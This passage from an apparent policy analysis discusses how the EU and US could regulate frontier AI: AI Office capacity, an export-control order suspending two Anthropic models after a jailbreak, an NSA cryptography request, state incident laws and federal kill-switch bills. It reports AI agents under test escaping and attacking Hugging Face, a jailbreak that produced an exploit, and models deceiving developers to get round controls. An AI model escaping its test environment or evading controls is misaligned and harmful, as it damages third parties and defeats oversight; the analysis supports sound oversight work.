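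If the courts side with the companies, the Commission will have no power over a model at the stage when its developer deliberately removes the safeguards. Even if the AI Act's strongest measures applied at that stage, they would be of little use, because withdrawing a model from the market has little effect when it is not yet on sale. It would make more sense to require better isolation of the test environment, or a monitor that stops the test when an agent reaches the internet.

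### Staff and speed

Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the office's work by making it the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms.

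Forty people are probably enough to send questions and read the answers, but they may not be enough to run several evaluations at once. For a single incident, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to an AI model. The AI Office can bring in outside experts, but Christoph thinks that few people are qualified to test the most advanced models. Many of them presumably have contracts with the developers, which the Commission must consider when judging whether an expert is independent.

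According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report. These would be valuable even if rarely used, because a developer that expects an independent test has less reason to exaggerate its own results.

The Digital Services Act is the closest guide to how quickly the Commission is likely to act. The act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, it will have taken the same four months. Christoph notes that none of the early Digital Services Act cases led to a fine within a year, and the fine against X took two years. At that pace, a decision on the break-ins would come in December 2028. By then, both companies will probably have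 replaced every model involved several times over.

The new cases could go faster, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published detailed accounts of what happened. But the Commission has never applied these rules, and it will have to deal with the research exemption. It may also face pressure from the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

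Binding commitments would be much quicker than a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic could now drop the safeguards they added after the break-ins whenever they liked. If they offered those safeguards as commitments, the Commission could make them binding and reopen the case if either company broke them. The companies might well agree, because they would avoid a fine by committing to something they are already doing. However, no court would then decide whether the AI Act covers a model under test, so the question would remain unsettled for the next developer whose agents escape.

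## The United States: orders, incident reports and proposed powers to block a model

No US federal law lets an authority block an AI model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two new models, then lifted the controls 18 days later. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, and members of Congress have proposed several bills that would create a power to block a model.

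### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After the government heard about this, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June.

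Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

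### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Lutnick's letter is the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

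Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. But Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality, and he identified no military use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

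Both provisions apply only to exports. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls do not cover it.

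The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of doing. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. That would be a good reason to block such answers, but not to require a licence for a foreigner to ask Fable for something harmless, such as a recipe. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which did not settle whether he had the power to impose them.

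### The evidence against Fable

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled a cyberweapon. He also said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

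Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison.

If Anthropic is right, the case for the shutdown was very weak, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from Haiku. The shutdown would then have averted almost no harm, and the threshold for acting would have been close to 100%. The government could reply that a jailbreak found so soon after release might be the first of many, and a later one might unlock everything Mythos can do. That danger would be serious, but Amazon's finding was poor evidence for it, and a few days of testing would have produced better evidence.

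Lutnick's order also did not match the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order was written to cut off only foreign users. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The order also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to fix the fault.

### How the ban ended

Senior Anthropic executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, numbering about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick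 lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of this involved checking users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the concern about foreign users, which suggests that their nationality was never the main problem.

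Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). A review might have answered the suspicion that the order was political. Anthropic was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the ban. But the White House also put pressure on a rival, asking OpenAI in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

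### The NSA's request about cryptography

The government made another request in the autumn, this time about research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The next day The New York Times reported that both companies had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request.

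Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) described this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

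A day later, anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also paused such work in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). Both accounts may be partly right. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine the research to small teams that coordinate closely with the NSA, so the companies could have stopped their wider research while still testing each new model before release. Outsiders can't check this because the companies have not explained which work stopped.

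A pause makes some sense while banks, hospitals and others replace their cryptography, because a new method of attack could leak before they finish. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their systems. But the security expert Christopher Soghoian argues that foreign companies will do the research instead. His objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, so the NSA should have set an end date.

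A company can refuse a request, but after June each of these companies knew that the government might follow a refusal with an order. A company also cannot appeal a request. The NSA is now considering formal rules, including security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Such rules could discourage the reporting that first alerted the government if companies expect each discovery to bring new restrictions.

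### Incident reports in California and New York

State laws require much less of developers, but their requirements are set out in published rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act is aimed at much the same companies.

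| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the most serious risks | No protection of its own, so staff rely on general labour law |
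| Power to stop a model | None | None |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agent break-ins of July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI and Anthropic could probably argue that they did not have to report them to California.

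SB 53 protects covered staff who take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside assessors such as METR, so a safety researcher fired for speaking to METR would probably need a different legal defence.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. By the deterrence formula from the first section, a company that expected to save more than $1 million by hiding one incident would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught. But a public finding that it had hidden a dangerous incident might cost it far more in lost customers.

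The public has had little chance to see how SB 53 works. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, which could reveal incidents that a company failed to notice or report.

### The three federal proposals

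Developers have so far made only voluntary promises at the federal level. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety audits (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). A White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

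By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stricter proposals, which are compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
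| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company |

The proposals differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model without approval, so a lack of evidence would keep it off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release a model unless the government intervened, so a lack of evidence would allow the release. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a standard that would be very broad unless the regulator defined it.

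Anthropic has proposed criteria that could help with such a definition. Anthropic would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator should not let a developer write the test for its own products, but the first criterion is hard to dispute. If Lutnick had applied it in June, he would have had to compare Fable with other models before acting.

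The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would help a victim like Hugging Face, whose losses from a break-in might otherwise be hard to recover. The Act would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, which neither of the other proposals would do. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

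None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

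A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have applied to that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model, because it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others.

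Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill needs the signature of a president who has encouraged the industry to police itself. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Whether release should need approval

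Supporters of approval before release can point out that some harm is irreversible. A hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital keeps the stolen records after the model goes offline. Developers also bear only part of the harm, so they may accept more risk than the public would. Withdrawing a model after release is also disruptive. By June, Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and companies had built it into their products.

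The government has already been deciding who may use some new models. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If officials will delay releases anyway, a law could at least require them to give reasons, meet deadlines and treat companies equally. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

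Opponents can reply that a licence gives officials power over every developer, including those that have quarrelled with the Pentagon. Approval may also provide less protection than it appears to. Anthropic worked with the American and British governments and outside testers for weeks before it released Fable, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Amazon still found a jailbreak within days of the release. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a regulator that required it might never approve a model.

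Whether requiring approval before release is worthwhile depends heavily on how long approval takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in 20 is seriously dangerous and that evaluators would catch the danger half the time. Approval would then stop one dangerous release for every 40 models. If it delayed each model by 30 days, the delays would total 1,200 days. They would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented were greater than the benefit to the public of having a new model instead of the previous one for 1,200 days. A model that helped criminals shut down hospitals might do that much harm, but a flattering chatbot would not.

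If evaluators worked alongside the developer's own safety team, they might add only three days, and the total delay would fall to 120 days. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, although evaluators who work there for years may come to share the company's point of view. A law could also set a deadline after which the developer may release the model unless the regulator has given written reasons for blocking it.

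Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during testing. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluation before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells one. That requirement might still not cover the tests themselves, because evaluators have to run a model to find out how dangerous it is.
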